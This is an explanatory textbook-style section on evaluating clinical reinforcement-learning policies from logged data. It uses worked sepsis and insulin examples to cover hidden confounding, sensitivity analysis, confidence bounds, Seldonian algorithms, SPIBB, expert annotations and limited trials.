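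Analysts can also raise the effective sample size by softening the policy. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) evaluates a policy that takes the recommended action with probability 0.9 and otherwise acts as the doctors do. A patient whose treatment differs from the recommendation at one step has an importance ratio of 0.1 for that step instead of 0. This is reasonable if the hospital will deploy the softened policy, but deploying the original would change patients' treatment more than the policy that was evaluated.

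### Hidden confounding

A *hidden confounder* is an unrecorded cause of both the action and the outcome, like the siren missing from the delivery robot's log. It can bias every estimator that uses the log, even if all the weights are small.

Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the records, but their doctors can see that half are frail. Without a certain drug, 10% of the sturdy patients and 50% of the frail ones die. The drug raises both death rates by five percentage points. Doctors give it to 80% of the sturdy patients and 20% of the frail ones.

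| | Sturdy | Frail | Deaths | Recorded mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received the drug | 400 | 100 | 60 + 55 = 115 | 23% |
| Did not receive it | 100 | 400 | 10 + 200 = 210 | 42% |

Overall mortality is 32.5%. Because the log doesn't record frailty, the fitted probability of receiving the drug is 0.5 for everyone. When we evaluate a policy that gives the drug to everyone, each treated patient gets a weight of 2, and the estimated mortality is 23%. The true mortality under that policy would be 35%.

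The first four checks pass. The log contains many examples of both actions, the effective sample size is 500, the largest weight is 2 and the average weight is 1. The direct method and the doubly robust estimator also give 23%. That figure is still wrong, and a larger log would make people more confident in it without correcting it.

In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022), the learned policies consistently recommended vasopressors for sepsis patients who were close to death, whereas doctors gave them in only about 40% of such cases, and less often still in the last ten hours. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that families often decide, after talking to the doctor, to stop extraordinary measures, and that the training data did not include these decisions. Without them, deliberately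 stopping treatment looks the same in the data as a medical mistake followed by death.

A *sensitivity analysis* measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the unrecorded factor could double or halve a patient's odds of receiving the drug. The true probability of treatment then lies between 1/3 and 2/3, so each treated patient's weight should be between 1.5 and 3. In the worst case, every treated patient who died has a weight of 3 and every treated survivor has a weight of 1.5. The estimated mortality is then 37%, which is higher than under the doctors. The policy's apparent benefit holds in the worst case only if the hidden factor changes the odds by a factor of less than about 1.6, and in the example frailty changes them by a factor of four.

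The true factor can't be determined from the log, so someone who knows the work must judge what is plausible. Long tasks make this harder because the uncertainty can multiply at each decision. With a factor of 1.6 at each of 13 steps, a patient's weight can vary by a factor of about 450. Hongseok Namkoong and colleagues showed in 2020 that useful limits are still possible if the hidden cause affects only one decision.

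The stroke study used a related measure, the E-value, which is how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away an effect. The gain of 0.0101 had a high E-value of 18.37, but Rhee obtained it by dividing the gain by its standard error, so it partly measures statistical precision, which a hidden cause doesn't reduce. Rhee notes that the method does not test for confounding built into the reward.

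### Lower confidence bounds

Engineers can use the data to calculate a lower bound on the policy's value that holds with, say, 95% confidence, and judge the policy by that bound rather than by its estimated value. Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh developed this approach for off-policy data in 2015 and called it *high-confidence off-policy evaluation*.

Scale the returns to lie between 0 and 1, and let $c$ be the largest possible weighted return. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, then gives a lower bound that fails with probability at most $\delta$:

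$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iG_i\;-\;c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose survival counts as 1, the estimate from 1,000 patients is 0.85, and no weight can exceed 4. With $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 0.15 and the lower bound is 0.70. If the doctors' survival rate is 0.80, the new policy fails the test even though its estimate is higher. With 10,000 patients, the bound rises to about 0.80. With 1,000 patients and weights that can reach 20, the bound is only 0.08.

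For the 20-step coin-toss task, with its largest weight of about a million, a margin of 0.1 would require more than 100 trillion trajectories. Thomas and his co-authors therefore capped large weighted returns. If returns cannot be negative, capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true value. For example, if a cap of 4 lowers the estimate from 0.85 to 0.80 in the case where weights can reach 20, the bound rises from 0.08 to 0.65. Analysts must choose the cap on separate data, because choosing the cap that gives the best bound on the same data would invalidate the bound.

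The same reasoning protects against missing actions. In the example with mild and critical patients, the ordinary estimate of survival for the never-treat policy is 450 × 0.98 × 2/1,000 = 88.2%. The dangerous policy fails because this is below the doctors' 94.2%. The 100 critical patients add nothing to the average, as if they had all died. If analysts instead record death as 1 and survival as 0, these patients count as survivors. The protection therefore works only if zero stands for the worst outcome and the estimate is not self-normalised.

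The bound still assumes that the behaviour probabilities are right, that no hidden cause affects the decisions, that trajectories are independent, and that future patients resemble past ones. It also applies only to a single policy chosen without the test data. If engineers run independent tests on 20 bad policies at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes by luck is up to 64%.

Researchers often replace exact bounds with bootstrap intervals, which need less data but are only approximate. The AI Clinician's developers used a bootstrap interval and acknowledged that it could be biased because the weighted estimate is biased.

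### Algorithms that may return no policy

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, built such tests into the learning algorithm. They called the result a *Seldonian algorithm*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user defines a measure of harm $g$, where a value above zero is unacceptable, and the algorithm must satisfy

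$$\Pr\bigl(g(a(D))\le 0\bigr)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $a(D)$ is the policy that the algorithm returns from dataset $D$. A typical version works as follows.

1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to find a promising policy that it expects to pass the test.
3. It uses the second part to compute a high-confidence bound on the harm.
4. It returns the policy if the bound is acceptable. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found", or keeps the old policy.

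Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on simulated insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, defining harm as an increase in dangerously low blood sugar. A standard learning algorithm often proposed harmful policies, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm proposed none in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of data. Zero failures in 200 trials is good evidence that its failure rate in that simulator was below about 1.5%.

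With $\delta=0.05$, the guarantee allows the algorithm to return an unacceptable policy from up to one dataset in twenty. It covers only the average amount of low blood sugar, so an approved policy can still harm an individual patient. An algorithm that always returned "no solution found" would also satisfy the guarantee, so engineers need to report how often the algorithm returns a policy as well as how often it returns an unacceptable one.

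### Falling back on the old policy where data are thin

A single pass-or-fail test may reject a policy that is excellent for common cases because the data contain too little information about rare ones. Romain Laroche, Paul Trichelair and Rémi Tachet des Combes addressed this in 2019 with *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB). The method counts how often each action appears in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must take that action in that state as often as the old one did. Among the other actions, it may choose the one with the highest estimated value.

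Suppose doctors choose treatments A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in some state, and the log contains 70, 20 and 10 examples. With a threshold of 15 examples, the new policy must keep C at 0.1, but it can move the other 0.9 to whichever of A and B looks better. With a threshold of 100, it must keep all three of the doctors' probabilities.

SPIBB avoids relying on value estimates for rare actions and lets the policy improve in one state even when data are thin in others. However, it requires access to the old policy and retains that policy's harmful behavior where data are thin. If the old policy took a dangerous action 10% of the time and the log holds few examples of it, the new policy will also take that action 10% of the time.

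The formal guarantee needs far more data than the counts in this example. Its proof relies on a bound on the error in the estimated transition probabilities. With 750 states and 25 actions, as in the AI Clinician, keeping that total error below 0.1 for every state-action pair would require about 100,000 examples of each pair. A threshold of 15 is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't provide the guarantee.

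### When the reward is wrong or the world changes

Lower bounds, Seldonian tests and SPIBB all compare policies by a chosen measure, and do not prevent harms that the measure omits. For example, an insulin policy can avoid low blood sugar by giving too little insulin. It would pass a safety test for low blood sugar while leaving blood sugar too high, unless the user had also listed high blood sugar as a harm. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not prevent undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

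The guarantees also hold only under the conditions that produced the data. South Korean stroke guidelines changed in 2018, and Rhee found that a policy trained on earlier patients agreed with only 65.4% of doctors' treatment choices afterwards. A hospital that had computed a 95% bound in 2017 could not have relied on it in 2019. Deploying a policy can also change the conditions if doctors begin to trust the system, record different information or send it harder cases. Engineers therefore need to decide in advance which changes in patients, treatments or outcomes would lead them to suspend the policy, and keep the old one ready to replace it.

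### Asking experts about the missing outcomes

Expert review can catch errors that numerical checks miss. A specialist would immediately question a policy that withholds treatment from critical patients. Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy whose only decision was when to insert a breathing tube. It chose to do so noticeably more often than doctors did, because it had learned to identify patients who needed extra care and had no other treatment available. The overuse disappeared when they gave the policy more treatments.

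Experts can also supply some of the missing data by estimating what would have happened if a patient had received a different treatment, as Shengpu Tang and Jenna Wiens proposed in 2023. Adding these *counterfactual annotations* to the log as new patients would change the mix of patients. In the example with 100 critical patients among 1,000, adding an imagined untreated copy of each critical patient would raise the share of critical cases from 10% to 18%. Tang and Wiens instead split each patient's weight between the recorded outcome and the annotated ones, which keeps the mix the same.

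With accurate annotations for the critical patients, the estimated mortality of the never-treat policy rises from 2% to the correct 10.8%. If the experts are too optimistic and predict 70% mortality without treatment instead of 90%, the estimate is 8.8%, which is too low but still high enough to reject the policy. Tang and Wiens found that their method beat ordinary importance sampling in simple decision problems and a simulated medical task, and tolerated imperfect annotations.

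Annotations only partly solve the problem because they are opinions about outcomes that nobody observed. They are least certain for unusual treatments, where the log also has the least data. Annotators who see only the record also don't know how frail the patient looked or what the family decided.

### From an estimate to a limited trial

The value of a treatment policy depends on what doctors do with its advice, and an average estimate can support deployment even if the policy is least reliable in the complex cases where doctors most need help. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a sepsis system on the records of 6,928 patients. The weighted importance sampling estimate favoured the system by 2.97 (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61). For complex cases, the estimate was negative under three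 of the four definitions used. None of these negative estimates was clearly different from zero, but in two of the three groups the system did significantly worse than in the remaining patients.

They then ran a randomised experiment with 228 critical care physicians, using written cases instead of real patients. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated the possible treatments in advance. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of decisions, and those who saw a single recommendation did so in 56.3%. Always following the recommendation would have led to an optimal treatment in only 31.8% of decisions. The physicians often improved on poor advice by choosing a similar but better treatment.

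Off-policy evaluation usually estimates how a policy would perform if everyone always followed it. In this experiment, that would have been far worse than using the policy as the physicians did. But the evidence that the advice helped is weak, because the difference between 56.3% and 47.1% was not statistically significant. Some physicians also followed bad recommendations. Without advice, the physicians chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, which suggests that expert opinion is an uncertain standard for difficult patients.

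A limited trial with patients can start with a rule for stopping early and with doctors free to override the system. Assigning patients or wards at random removes the hidden confounding that no analysis of the log can rule out. If a serious harm affects one patient in 100, a trial that gives 300 patients the new policy has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Showing that mortality has fallen from 20% to 18% would take about 6,000 patients in each group. So a small trial is a reasonable way to look for common harms, but it usually can't confirm the modest improvement that made the policy attractive.
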